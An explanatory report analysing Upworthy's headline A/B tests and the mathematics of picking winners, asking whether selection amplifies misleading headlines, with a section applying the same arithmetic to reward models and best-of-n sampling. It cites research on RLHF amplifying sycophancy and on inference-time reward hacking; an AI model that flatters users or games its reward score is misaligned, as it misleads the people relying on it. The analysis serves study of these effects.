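# Whether A/B testing discovers deception when people write every variant

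## What does the test do, and what is in dispute?

An A/B test randomly assigns people to see different versions, or *variants*, of a headline, an offer or a message and compares how they respond. It can have more than two variants. Whoever runs the test picks a *metric*, such as clicks or sign-ups, to decide the outcome. The variant that scores highest is the *winner*, and everyone sees it from then on.

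Technology companies and political campaigns used such tests routinely before online publishers took them up in the early 2010s. The dispute is about tests in which the winning variant turns out to mislead people. People wrote every variant, including the winner, and the software only assigned visitors and counted the results. One could say that the test discovered deception nobody had asked for, or that people produced the deception and the test only selected it.

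The best public record of such tests comes from Upworthy, an American website that started in 2012 and aimed to draw huge audiences to socially worthwhile material, much of it video clips from other sites. At its peak it reached close to 90 million people a month, according to KPBS's *Upworthy Was One Of The Hottest Sites Ever* (2017). In *The Upworthy Research Archive*, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) published the company's log of all 32,487 tests it ran between January 2013 and April 2015, which included 150,817 variants.

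### From 25 drafts to one headline

At Upworthy, a staff member called a curator searched the web for something worth promoting and then wrote 25 headlines for it. The team cut the list to a few finalists and ran experiments to determine the winner, according to *Why The Title Matters More Than The Talk*, Upworthy's summary of a talk by its co-founder Peter Koechley. The quota of 25 was meant to push writers past their first ideas. Upworthy warned them in a 2012 slide deck, quoted in Nieman Lab's *Negative words in news headlines generate more clicks* (2023), that "#24 will suck. Then #25 will be a gift from the headline gods". Adam Mordecai, one of the site's headline writers, gave the same reason in an answer reprinted in UCreative's *Upworthy Creates 25 Headlines per Article. Should You?* (2014). He expected 20 of the 25 to be worthless, but said that around headline 21 a writer gets desperate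 and tries something far from the usual.

Editors did the first sorting by hand. The archive holds another 78,232 headline-and-image combinations that never ran in a test, among them drafts that writers never submitted and proposals that editors turned down. Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024), in *LOLA*, counted the headlines in 17,681 of the tests that did run. Half had exactly four, and the average was 4.37. Those four or so headlines were the *pool*, the set of variants among which selection takes place. (The word can also mean the source that supplies them, here the curator's drafts.)

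The finalists then went into Upworthy's testing software. When a visitor requested a page on the site, the server picked one finalist at random, with equal probability, and showed it there as a preview of the story. The groups of visitors who received different headlines therefore differed only by chance, so a large enough gap in their behaviour must come from the headlines. Researchers still rely on this property. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) takes 417 Upworthy tests that compared a question headline with one that was not a question, and treats the gap in clicks as a causal effect. However, the team behind the Upworthy Research Archive later found systematic problems with the randomization in 22 percent of the tests, from a period between June 2013 and January 2014.

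For each headline the software counted how many visitors received it and how many of them clicked. Clicks divided by views give the *click-through rate*. Ye and colleagues reprint the counts from a test about fracking, the extraction of gas by fracturing rock, in New York State:

| Variant | Views | Clicks | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" | 2,675 | 15 | 0.56% |
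| "How YOU Can Help New York Stay Un-Fracked …" | 2,639 | 19 | 0.72% |
| "Why Yoko Ono Is The Only Thing Standing Between New York And … Fracking" | 2,734 | 34 | 1.24% |

Click rates this low were normal. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, found an average of 1.39 percent across 12,448 tests. The Ono headline drew more than twice the rate of the weakest one. Its lead over the runner-up is less certain, because with so few clicks, two equally attractive headlines would show a gap that large about one time in twenty.

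Editors watched the counts on a dashboard and decided when to end a test. Nitsuh Abebe's 2014 report for *New York* magazine, excerpted by the blog Balloon Juice, says that Upworthy at some stage replaced the numbers with labels such as "bestish" and "very likely worse". Hard numbers had too much influence on the curators. Editors usually published the leading variant, but former staff told Matias and colleagues that editors sometimes overrode the score, and that an editor who disliked the result could adjust the variants and start a new test. Once editors chose a headline, the site showed only that one. Ye and colleagues found that tests took up 22.9 percent of Upworthy's traffic, so most traffic went to headlines that editors had already chosen.

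### What a click measures

Upworthy wanted people to pay attention to stories that matter. Nobody can count that directly, so the company counted clicks. A click is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what one cares about.

Clicks proved to be an unreliable proxy for readers' interest. Facebook's engineers saw that people often clicked on headlines like Upworthy's but did not stay long on the sites, and that many heavily clicked stories drew few shares. Facebook changed its news feed to show such stories less often, and Upworthy's traffic fell from a high of 87 million visitors a month to about 20 million by November 2014, according to KPBS. Upworthy's co-founder Eli Pariser suspected that Facebook mainly wanted to promote its own content. Upworthy dropped that style of headline. "We sort of unleashed a monster," Koechley told a conference (Ingram, 2015, *Upworthy pivoted, and you’ll never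 guess what happened next*).

Part of the problem is that the software logged each click before the visitor saw the article. During a test, visitors saw only the headline and sometimes a picture before clicking. A reader who clicked because of a false impression and was then disappointed therefore added as much to the score as a reader who had understood what the article offered.

### Misleading, false and deceptive

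A headline is *misleading* if it is likely to leave an ordinary reader with a false belief that matters to the reader's choice, whatever the writer intended. Consumer law uses a similar definition. The US Federal Trade Commission treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and likely to affect what they do (FTC 2016, restating its 1983 policy). The European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) also covers factually correct information if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer. As worded, neither standard depends on the seller's intent.

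*Intentional deception* is the narrower term and means causing a false belief on purpose. A set of Upworthy drafts from 2012 shows how easily a headline can be false without it. Nieman Lab, a Harvard site that covers journalism, printed the headlines the team had brainstormed for a video of Luis Gutierrez, a member of the House of Representatives, on Arizona's immigration law. Eleven of them mistakenly refer to a senator or senators. The slip was probably harmless, since few people choose a video based on which chamber the speaker sits in. If it had concerned something readers cared about, the headline would have misled them even though nobody intended to deceive.

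The team settled on the headline "What Are Selena Gomez And Justin Bieber Doing In The House Of Representatives?" It presupposes that the two pop stars were in the House, though another draft suggests that only photographs of them were. Because the headline is a question, it makes no claim that could be false, but a reader who clicked to see the singers in Congress did so because of a false belief.

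The Ono headline, by contrast, is untrue if taken literally. WRVO's *Yoko Ono, Sean Lennon deliver letter to Cuomo on last day* (2013) describes Ono and Lennon arriving at the state capitol with a couple of dozen other activists, while anti-fracking groups delivered what they said were 204,000 signed comments. But many readers would have taken "the only thing standing between" as ordinary exaggeration and believed nothing false. Determining whether a headline misleads therefore requires finding out what readers came to believe, as well as checking its words against the facts.

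The device that made Upworthy famous, the "curiosity gap", is harder to classify. It means telling readers enough to make them curious but too little to satisfy them. Withholding a fact leaves readers without a belief rather than with a false one. A commenter on The Laboratorium's critical blog post *The Simple Distinction That Will Completely Change How You Think About Upworthy* (2013) defended the practice by asking whether comedians ought to open with the punchline out of respect for their audience. The defence is fair up to a point, but it fails when readers fill the gap with a wrong guess. Pariser scored one headline two out of ten and conceded to NPR that it was bad and misleading. It began "His first 4 sentences are interesting. The 5th blew my mind", and it led to a video about American health care, which no reader could have guessed.

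### Two readings of the result

One view, the *reporting view*, is that the test only shows which of several human-written options readers chose. If a misleading headline wins, somebody thought of it, somebody let it into the final four, readers clicked on it, and an editor published it. Facebook took a similar position on its own news feed, which KPBS summarized as users having decided through their clicks and shares.

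The reporting view is right that the test can only return a headline someone entered. It is also right that people at both ends of the process had the power to stop it, and Abebe's report mentions fact-checking along the way. But the phrase "what readers chose" is not quite accurate, because each visitor saw only one headline and either clicked or did not. No reader compared the four and preferred the misleading one, so that ranking existed only in the totals.

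The rival reading, the *search view*, treats the whole procedure as a search for whatever draws clicks. Writers produce many varied headlines, the software scores each one by its click-through rate, and the best one stays. If it disappoints the editors, the process repeats with new headlines. Because the click-through rate does not measure accuracy, the search will tend to end on misleading headlines if those draw more clicks, even when every writer is honest and nobody has noticed which drafts mislead. Abebe described curators who kept writing and testing until the results were "maximally explosive". Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told NPR that Upworthy had "really optimized" a technique of manipulating people through headlines.

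The test produces knowledge nobody had before, which supports the search view. Ye and colleagues gave people pairs of headlines whose click-through rates differed significantly and asked which one was catchier. The answers were not significantly better than guesses. The respondents were not professional editors, but a newsroom whose editors could spot the winner would have had little reason to run 32,487 tests. So the person who wrote the misleading headline may well not have known, or been able to know, that it was the one that would spread.

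Its weak point is the "if", because a headline can draw clicks without misleading people, and sometimes the less misleading headline draws more. Mordecai's first headline about Todd Akin, a congressman who had claimed that women's bodies prevent pregnancy after rape, called Akin "A Horrible Human Being", and no one clicked. "A Congressman On A Science Committee Doesn't Understand How Science Works" did far better and gave readers more information about the story. *When curiosity gaps backfire* recounts an early success of Upworthy's founders that came from retitling a video called "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family". As "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", it drew 17 million views, and the new title is more informative for anyone who has never heard of Wahls. Abebe reported that by 2014, plainly descriptive headlines were starting to beat curiosity-gap headlines in Upworthy's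 own tests.

The two camps could agree on every step of the procedure and still disagree. The dispute is partly about facts, such as how often misleading variants enter the pool and how much of an advantage they have there. The rest is about what "find" means, and whether a process can find something that a person had already written.

### When a model writes the variants

The reporting view relies on the fact that people wrote every variant. AI developers use a similar kind of selection on text that a model wrote. A *reward model* predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Developers show people pairs of answers to the same question, record which answer they prefer, and train the reward model to give that answer the higher score. It can then score answers that no person has rated. Like a click, the score is a proxy. Ye and colleagues built something similar for headlines by training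 a language model on past Upworthy tests to predict click-through rates. It picked the top headline in 46.86 percent of new tests, compared with about 33 percent for random guessing.

*Best-of-n sampling* uses such a score to select an answer. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same question can yield a different answer each time. The developer draws *n* answers, the reward model scores all of them, and the user receives only the one with the highest score. With *n* = 4, the procedure closely resembles an Upworthy test in which one model replaces the curator and another replaces the visitors.

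## How much can picking winners raise the share of misleading content?

The search view depends on misleading headlines drawing more clicks. If they do, we can calculate how much a test raises their share, and the same arithmetic applies to best-of-n sampling.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved the central formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, while studying language models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that a reward model scores highly. Sycophancy means agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false. Their theorem about best-of-n sampling holds for any trait that an item can have or lack, including whether a headline misleads.

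### The covariance identity

Imagine the large pool of headlines that a newsroom's writers might produce, and let *p* be the share of them that mislead. An editor draws *n* headlines from the pool independently, tests them and publishes the one with the highest score. For now, assume that the test measures each headline's appeal exactly and that no two headlines tie.

Each headline has two numbers. The first, *g*, is 1 if the headline misleads and 0 if it does not. The other, *U*, is its rank in the pool as a fraction, meaning the share of the pool that scores no higher. A headline with *U* = 0.9 does at least as well as 90 percent of the pool. The identity is then

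(share of winners that mislead) − *p* = *n* × Cov(*g*, *U*ⁿ⁻¹)

Cov stands for covariance, the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive when the two tend to be high together.

A given headline wins if the other *n* − 1 all score lower. Each scores lower independently with probability *U*, so the headline wins with probability *U*ⁿ⁻¹. Any of the *n* headlines could win, so the chance that a misleading one wins is *n* times the average of *g* × *U*ⁿ⁻¹.

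The average of *U*ⁿ⁻¹ is 1/*n*, because each of the *n* headlines is equally likely to win before the scores are known. So *p*, the average of *g*, equals *n* × (average of *g*) × (average of *U*ⁿ⁻¹). Subtracting *p* from the chance that a misleading headline wins leaves *n* times the covariance. This derivation, like that of Shapira and colleagues, assumes a single top scorer. Real click counts can tie, which makes the formula slightly inexact.

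The weight *n* × *U*ⁿ⁻¹ is a headline's chance of winning divided by its chance of being published if the editor chose at random. With four variants, a headline in the middle of the pool has a weight of 0.5 and the best headline has a weight of 4. With 25 variants, the middle headline's weight falls to about 1.5 in a million. The top tenth of the pool supplies 34 percent of winners with four variants and 93 percent with 25. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) write the same rule as an integral in *Whether or Where?* and point out that with 64 draws, about half of all winners come from the top 1 percent.

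The formula does not by itself imply that testing raises the share of misleading headlines. If misleading headlines tend to rank low, the covariance is negative and the test lowers their share. If they rank no differently from honest ones, their share stays at *p*, however many variants the editor tests.

Biologists have had a close relative of this formula, the Price equation, for half a century. It describes how the average of a trait changes between one set of things and the next. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives the change as the sum of a selection term and a transmission term. The selection term is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, which is an item's share of the later set divided by its share of the earlier one. The transmission term covers changes to the items themselves. If the items do not change, the covariance is the whole of the change,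 a special case that *The Price Equation Program* also sets out.

A headline's wording doesn't change between the test and the front page, so only the selection term of the Price equation remains, and *n* × *U*ⁿ⁻¹ is the headline's expected fitness. If an editor rewrote winners before publishing them, the equation would also need a transmission term. Gardner notes that other sciences have taken up the equation, and Frank uses it to express natural selection and machine-learning algorithms in a common form in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025).

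The identity shares a limitation with the Price equation. Gardner discusses the complaint that the equation is true but empty, like a footballer explaining that the team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that it defines selection and was never meant to predict its results. Likewise, nobody can deduce from the identity that misleading headlines rank high, but it does determine what one would have to measure, namely how misleading headlines rank in the pool and, above all, how many are near the top.

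### The limit set by the writers

A misleading winner requires at least one misleading entrant. Each entrant is honest with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* are honest with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Therefore

share of winners that mislead ≤ 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Researchers who sample many answers from a language model use the same expression for the chance that at least one answer is correct. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) gives it in the approximate form 1 − e^(−*np*). A perfect selector, which picks a correct answer whenever there is one, would reach this limit. In a headline test, the share of misleading winners reaches the limit only if every misleading headline outscores every honest one.

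If *p* is zero, no amount of testing can produce a misleading winner, so this part of the reporting view is a theorem. But "honest" here describes the headlines, not the writers, because *p* also counts headlines that mislead by accident.

When a small share *p* of the pool is misleading, the share among winners of tests with *n* variants can reach at most just under *n* × *p*. Testing four variants can therefore at most quadruple the share, so if 1 percent of the pool is misleading, at most about 3.9 percent of winners will be.

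The formula assumes that the variants are independent, but headline drafts for one story often are not, because one person usually writes them from one understanding of the facts. Eleven of the Gutierrez drafts shared the same mistake about senators. In the extreme case, either all of a story's drafts mislead or none do, so choosing among them leaves the share of misleading winners at *p*. Without independence, the limit on that share is the share of tests in which at least one variant misleads.

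### A worked example

This example is the report's own calculation and uses invented inputs. Suppose 20 percent of the headlines in the pool are misleading. A headline's appeal, the click-through rate it would get with unlimited visitors, follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) on some suitable scale. Misleading and honest headlines have the same spread, but the misleading ones average one standard deviation higher.

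With two variants, one can do the sum by hand. A random misleading headline outscores a random honest one 76 percent of the time and another misleading one half the time. Its average rank in the pool is therefore 0.8 × 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.5, which is about 0.708, compared with 0.5 for the whole pool. The covariance between *g* and *U* is 0.2 × (0.708 − 0.5), or about 0.042. Twice that is 0.083, so the share of misleading winners rises from 20 to about 28 percent. Larger values of *n* require numerical integration:

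| Variants (*n*) | Winner misleads | Limit set by the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 28% | 36% |
| 4 | 38% | 59% |
| 25 | 61% | 99.6% |

With four variants, the share of misleading headlines is nearly twice as high among winners as in the pool. With 25, most winners are misleading, even though only one in five headlines in the pool is.

The row for four variants is the closest to what Upworthy's software did. Editors had already cut 25 drafts to about four by their own standards. That cut lowered *p* before the test began if they threw out misleading drafts, or raised it if they preferred sensational ones. The row for 25 shows what could happen if the software tested every draft.

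The size of the rise also depends on how mixed the pool is. For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance contains the factor *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the pool with the trait. This factor is largest when the pool is evenly split and close to zero when nearly all of the pool is the same. If only 1 percent of the headlines in the pool mislead, the same advantage of one standard deviation raises the misleading share of winners to about 2.2 percent when each test has four variants. That is a larger relative increase than in the main example, but about 98 in 100 winners are still honest.

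If misleading headlines are one standard deviation less appealing than honest ones, picking winners cuts their share from 20 percent to 7 percent with four variants and to about 3 percent with 25.

### Why the tails matter

The example assumed a normal distribution. That assumption makes little difference in a small test, but it can determine the result in a large one, because nearly all winners then come from the upper tail, the thin end of the distribution with the highest scores.

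The odds that a headline with a score of *s* misleads are the odds in the pool (1 to 4 in the example) multiplied by a ratio, which is how common that score is among misleading headlines divided by how common it is among honest ones. If misleading headlines have a fixed advantage of one unit, their score curve is the honest curve moved one unit to the right. The ratio is then the height of the honest curve at *s* − 1 divided by its height at *s*, so it depends on how steeply the curve falls.

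Because a normal curve falls ever more steeply, the ratio grows without limit as the score rises. It is about 4.5 at a score of 2 and about 12 at a score of 3. A headline with a high enough score is almost certainly misleading, so the misleading share tends to 1 as *n* grows.

An exponential tail falls by the same factor with every step, so the ratio stops growing. For a Laplace distribution (two exponential curves back to back) with a standard deviation of 1, the ratio levels off at about 4.1. That turns odds of 1 to 4 into roughly even odds, so the share of misleading content settles at 51 percent.

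A power-law tail flattens as scores increase. Far enough along it, scores of *s* − 1 and *s* are almost equally common, so the ratio falls back toward 1 and the share falls back toward *p*. An extreme score is then almost no evidence that the headline misleads, because one unit of advantage is trivial next to whatever else produced the score.

Gui and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind for a reward model whose score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error. As *n* grows, the winner's quality rises to the maximum with normal errors, reaches a plateau with exponential tails, and returns to the pool's average with heavy tails such as power laws. Replacing quality with "misleads" and error with the rest of a headline's appeal gives the three cases above. The percentages in the next table are this report's own calculations. They keep the 20 percent pool and the one-standard-deviation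 advantage, and the power-law column uses Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Variants (*n*) | Normal tails | Exponential tails | Power-law tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38% | 40% | 43% |
| 25 | 61% | 51% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 51% | 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 97% | 51% | 21% |
| No limit on *n* | 100% | 51% | 20% |

With four variants, the figures across the columns differ by only five percentage points, and power-law tails give the highest. The shape of the tail therefore hardly matters for tests of the size Upworthy ran. It starts to matter when someone compares hundreds or thousands of candidates, which is easy if a model writes them but hardly possible if a team of curators does.

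In the normal column, the share also approaches 100 percent very slowly. Gui and colleagues show that the remaining gap shrinks more slowly than any power of *n*. All three curves are idealizations. For instance, a click-through rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so no real set of headlines has a power-law tail that goes on forever.

Work on Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, has reached similar results. Clicks at Upworthy are a fair example of such a measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the damage depends on the tails of the gap between the measure and the goal, and that the effect is very weak when the gap follows a normal distribution. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, report that when the tails are light, the nature of the effect is the same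 whether or not the gap depends on the goal. This can't be true of every kind of dependence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes a case in which items of middling value have large normal errors and all others have none. Selecting ever harder on the measured score then yields items of average value, because only the middling ones have errors large enough to produce an extreme score.

### When averages and extremes disagree

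That last case shows that a difference in spread can outweigh a difference in averages. Yano and colleagues analysed this for a model's correct and incorrect answers, each with normally distributed scores. When *n* is small, the group with the higher average gains from selection. When *n* is large, the group with the wider spread wins, even if its average is lower. They estimate that the two groups' top scores draw level at around

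*n* = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

Misleading headlines may behave this way, usually repelling readers but occasionally attracting many. Suppose that they again make up 20 percent of the pool, and that their appeal averages one unit below that of honest headlines but has a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1. The formula puts the crossover at about seven variants. By this text's own calculation, the share of misleading winners falls to 13 percent with two variants and 12 percent with four, then rises to 16 percent with 25, 23 percent with 100 and 44 percent with 1,000. An editor who ran only small tests would correctly conclude that they reduce the share of misleading headlines, but that conclusion would not hold for tests with 100 or 1,000 variants.

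The identity explains the reversal. With two variants, the weight is 2 × *U*, so every part of the pool counts and only a headline's average rank matters. As *n* grows, *U*ⁿ⁻¹ becomes negligible except near the top of the pool, and a group can be common in the top thousandth even if it is rare in the upper half as a whole.

The disagreement can also go in the opposite direction. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which one group always scores 1, while the other usually scores 0 but occasionally scores much higher. To apply this to headlines, suppose every misleading headline scores 1, while nine in ten honest headlines score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Misleading headlines then have the higher average, 1 against 0.5. If 20 percent of the pool is misleading, misleading headlines win 45 percent of tests with four variants but only 12 percent of tests with 25, because a test that large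 usually includes an honest headline that scores 5.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) concludes that as *n* grows, the true value of the winner either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once. Gui and colleagues prove a weaker result, that the winner's true value cannot reverse direction more times than a plot of the average true value at each rank in the pool. That plot could have several turns if the pool mixes different kinds of story.

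A finding that misleading headlines get more clicks on average supports conclusions about tests with two or three variants, but it is weak evidence about the best of 100. For that, one would need to know what the top 1 percent looks like.

### How much selection a test applies

So far, *n* has stood for selection strength. Two other measures put the number of variants on a scale that makes different procedures comparable.

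The first counts information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Picking one of *n* variants supplies at most log₂ *n* bits, which is 2 bits for four variants and about 4.6 for 25. By this count, all the tests in the Upworthy archive supplied at most 72,000 bits, or 9 kilobytes, which is about as much as 1,500 words of plain text. The rest of the information in the winning headlines came from the people who wrote them.

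In the worked example, only two bits of information per test were enough to nearly double the share of misleading headlines, because the writers had already supplied misleading headlines to choose from.

Researchers who work on language models more often measure how far selection moves the distribution of outputs. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how likely each output is with and without selection. One takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two and averages it over the outputs that selection returns. In a headline test, the ratio is the weight *n* × *U*ⁿ⁻¹. Its logarithm is log *n* + (*n* − 1) × log *U*, and the average of log *U* among winners is −1/*n*. This gives

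log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

With natural logarithms, the formula gives 0.64 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) for four variants and 2.26 for 25. Picking from 25 variants instead of four, more than six times as many, moves the distribution about three and a half times as far.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the *n* draws are unlikely to include the same output twice, as is usually the case with whole headlines. It can be far too high when there are few possible outputs. In their example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, so the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as *n* increases.

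The same difference appears when we look only at whether the headline misleads. In the worked example, going from 20 to 38 percent is a shift of about 0.08 nats, out of 0.64 for the headlines as a whole. With 25 variants, the shift is about 0.39 out of 2.26. Most of the selection therefore acts on other things that make people click, such as famous names or a good story, but deception can still become much more common among the winners.

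Beirami and colleagues also show that the winner of *n* variants beats a fresh draw from the same pool at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time. That limit is 50 percent for one variant, 80 percent for four and 96 percent for 25, so most of the increase comes between one variant and four.

These measures all describe a single test. When writers imitate past winners, they change the pool of variants, and repeated rounds can raise the share of misleading content well beyond the limits given here.

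### Noise in choosing winners

Real tests can only estimate a headline's appeal from the clicks of a few thousand visitors. The measured score decides the winner, so *U* in the identity must be the rank of that score. Noise in the scores weakens the correlation between a headline's rank and whether it misleads. If the scores were pure noise, the covariance would be zero and the winner would mislead with probability *p*.

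The effect shrinks as noise grows relative to the real differences between headlines. If noise has the same spread as true appeal, measured scores vary about 1.4 times (√2) as much as true appeal, so an advantage of one standard deviation shrinks to 0.71 of one. In the worked example, this lowers the share of misleading winners from 28 to 26 percent with two variants, from 38 to 32 percent with four, and from 61 to 48 percent with 25.

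Noise on this scale is plausible for Upworthy. Each headline in the fracking test got about 2,700 views. With that many views and Upworthy's average click-through rate, chance typically shifts a measured rate by about 0.23 percentage points, which is more than the 0.16-point gap between the two weaker fracking headlines.

With normally distributed noise, the misleading share rises more slowly but still tends to 1 as the number of variants grows. However, Gui and colleagues show that if the noise has even a small heavy-tailed component, too rare to notice in a modest sample, the result eventually returns to the pool average. A logging fault that occasionally credits a headline with hundreds of false clicks could have this effect, because the winner of a very large test would usually be a headline with the fault.

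Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-n sampling with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Noise has a similar effect in a headline test. The top headline is likely to have had good luck as well as real appeal, so its measured lead tends to overstate its true lead. The overstatement is largest when the headlines are nearly equal and the editor tests many of them.

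More visitors mean less noise, so a test picks the best-performing headline more reliably. In the example, a site with enough visitors to make noise negligible would publish a misleading headline in 38 percent of its four-variant tests, compared with 32 percent for the site with noisy counts, even though both choose from the same drafts.

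## Do winning headlines mislead more than losing ones?

How much a test raises the share of misleading headlines depends on how well they score against honest ones for the same story. Upworthy's records should be useful for measuring this, because they give the score of every headline that ran, including the losers. Researchers have used the records to establish which wording draws clicks, but they measured emotional wording and missing information. A headline can have either without giving a false impression of its article.

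### What the archive records

Each row of the Upworthy archive describes one variant. It lists the headline, a code for the accompanying picture, the counts of views and clicks, and the article's opening sentence, which visitors saw only after clicking. Matias and colleagues count 538 million views and 8.2 million clicks in all. The archive doesn't include the pictures or the full articles, and no column rates a headline's accuracy.

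The archive's main strength is that each randomized test compares headlines for the same story. If a headline about a film star beats one about tax law, the reason may be the star. But when the story and picture are the same, only the wording can explain a real difference in clicks. Some tests also varied the picture, so several studies compare only headlines that ran with the same one.

Comparisons between tests have no such protection. Robertson and colleagues found that headlines drew fewer clicks the later Upworthy published them, perhaps because the style had lost its novelty. But the audience could also have changed. Upworthy staff told Matias and colleagues that one widely shared story about a celebrity could fill the site with that celebrity's fans for a day.

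The randomization fault of 2013 exposed about a fifth of the tests to the same problem. *TEA-Time* (2026) traces the fault to a misconfigured cache, a system that stores ready-made copies of pages. The cache served one variant at a time to everyone, so visitors who saw different headlines also came at different times. The 2023 studies discussed below appeared before the archive's team announced the fault in June 2024. The team worked on its update with the researchers behind six peer-reviewed studies. Matias wrote in a post for the Upworthy Research Archive (2024) that the story "had a happy ending", which suggests that the main findings survived. Some newer studies exclude the affected months.

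### Negative and emotional wording

Robertson and colleagues registered their hypotheses before receiving the records of 22,743 tests. They discarded tests with only one headline, most of which had compared pictures, and kept 12,448 tests with 53,699 headlines. They used a standard dictionary to identify positive and negative words, then used a statistical model to compare headlines for the same story, allowing for length and reading difficulty.

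In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3 percent and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent. These changes are relative, so at the average rate of 1.39 percent, one more negative word adds about three clicks per 10,000 views.

Alarm alone does not explain the effect. Words linked to sadness raised clicks slightly, and words linked to anger had no clear effect. Words linked to fear lowered clicks, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

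Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, arranged the same records into 24,333 pairs of headlines for the same story. Within pairs, the more successful headline again tended to have more negative words. It also tended to have more words such as "I" and "she", while "we" was more common in the less successful one. They found no significant effect of positive words, which makes the earlier result for those words less secure. One reason may be that the dictionary counts "pretty" as positive even in phrases like "pretty awful".

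Simpler headlines also get slightly more clicks. Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024), in *Reading dies in complexity*, found this both at Upworthy and in 7,371 tests at *The Washington Post*, with correlations of only 0.02 and 0.06.

All these features together only weakly predict which headline will win. The model that Gligorić and colleagues built from them picked the better headline in 54.4 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

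None of them makes a headline misleading, either. A negative word can even make a headline more informative. In one test that Robertson and colleagues reprint, the headline "If You Support Our Troops, Sacrifice at Least That Much To Them" drew clicks from 0.21 percent of visitors. A rival headline, which drew 0.92 percent, asked readers roughly to imagine being raped at work by someone whose boss then tries to silence them. The story seems to be about sexual assault in the armed forces. If so, the more negative headline also described it much better.

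### Withheld information

Upworthy's curiosity-gap headlines left out information to attract readers. Earlier experiments had produced mixed results on whether this works. *When curiosity gaps backfire* lists nine results, of which two favoured curiosity headlines, three favoured plain summaries and four showed no clear difference.

Marianne Aubin Le Quéré and J. Nathan Matias, who wrote the paper, suspected that the effect depends on how much a headline already tells the reader. They gave each headline a concreteness score from 0 to 5 by averaging ratings of its words. "Tomato" scores 5, as does the name of any person, place or organization, and "idea" scores 1.62. The scores correlated moderately (0.61) with the judgments of 176 people.

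Across 8,977 comparisons, moderately concrete headlines got the most clicks. In about 9 percent of the comparisons, the headlines were so vague on average that a more concrete one did better, while in 51 percent they were concrete enough that a vaguer one did better. The differences were modest even at the extremes. In the most concrete sets, the model's predicted click rate is 1.17 percent for a relatively vague headline and 1.06 percent for a relatively concrete one. In the vaguest sets, it is 0.91 percent for the more concrete headline and 0.86 percent for the vaguer one.

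*Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) includes an example of such vagueness. "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" drew 1.20 percent, while "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" drew 0.27 percent. The winner withholds the superhero's name, but one pair cannot show that this made the difference, since the losing headline also asks a question.

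Readers may fill such a gap with a wrong guess, so this evidence is more relevant to the disputed claim than the evidence on negative words. But concreteness is a poor measure of honesty. Upworthy's headline about Selena Gomez and Justin Bieber in the House of Representatives was misleading, yet it would score as highly concrete because it names two people and an institution.

### Does clickbait get more clicks?

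The word "clickbait" blurs these differences. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (Ottaviani, Nickl and colleagues, 2021) separates clickbait as a style, with features such as sensational language, from clickbait as an effect, meaning whatever attracts the most clicks. Clickbait in the second sense always wins, but only by definition.

*Does Clickbait Actually Attract More Clicks?* (Molina, Sundar and colleagues, 2021) tested seven headline features that publishers and researchers associate with clickbait, including questions, lists and superlatives. In the first experiment, 149 people each saw eight headlines about different stories and could press "read more" on any of them. Plain headlines got 84 clicks, more than any clickbait style. Lists came second with 77, and headlines with words like "should" or "must" came last with 55.

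Because the stories differed, people may have been responding to the subject. The second experiment therefore used a single story, about a secret nuclear deal with Iran, and a former journalist wrote the clickbait headlines for it. Each of 249 people saw one of eight headlines. The headlines did not differ significantly in clicks or in how deceptive people thought they were. This is weak evidence of no effect, because with about 31 people per headline, the experiment could have detected only fairly large differences, not ones as small as the effects at Upworthy.

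The researchers then ran 371 published headlines through four automatic clickbait detectors. All four classified only 47 percent of them the same way. With three of the detectors, lists and headlines containing words like "this" drew more shares, comments and reactions than headlines classed as plain, but with the fourth they did not. Whether clickbait appears to increase engagement therefore depends partly on which detector is used.

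### False impressions of the article

None of these studies compares tested headlines with their articles, so none tests the central claim that misleading headlines beat honest ones for the same story. The 2.3 percent gain from a negative word is not an estimate of how much a headline gains by misleading readers.

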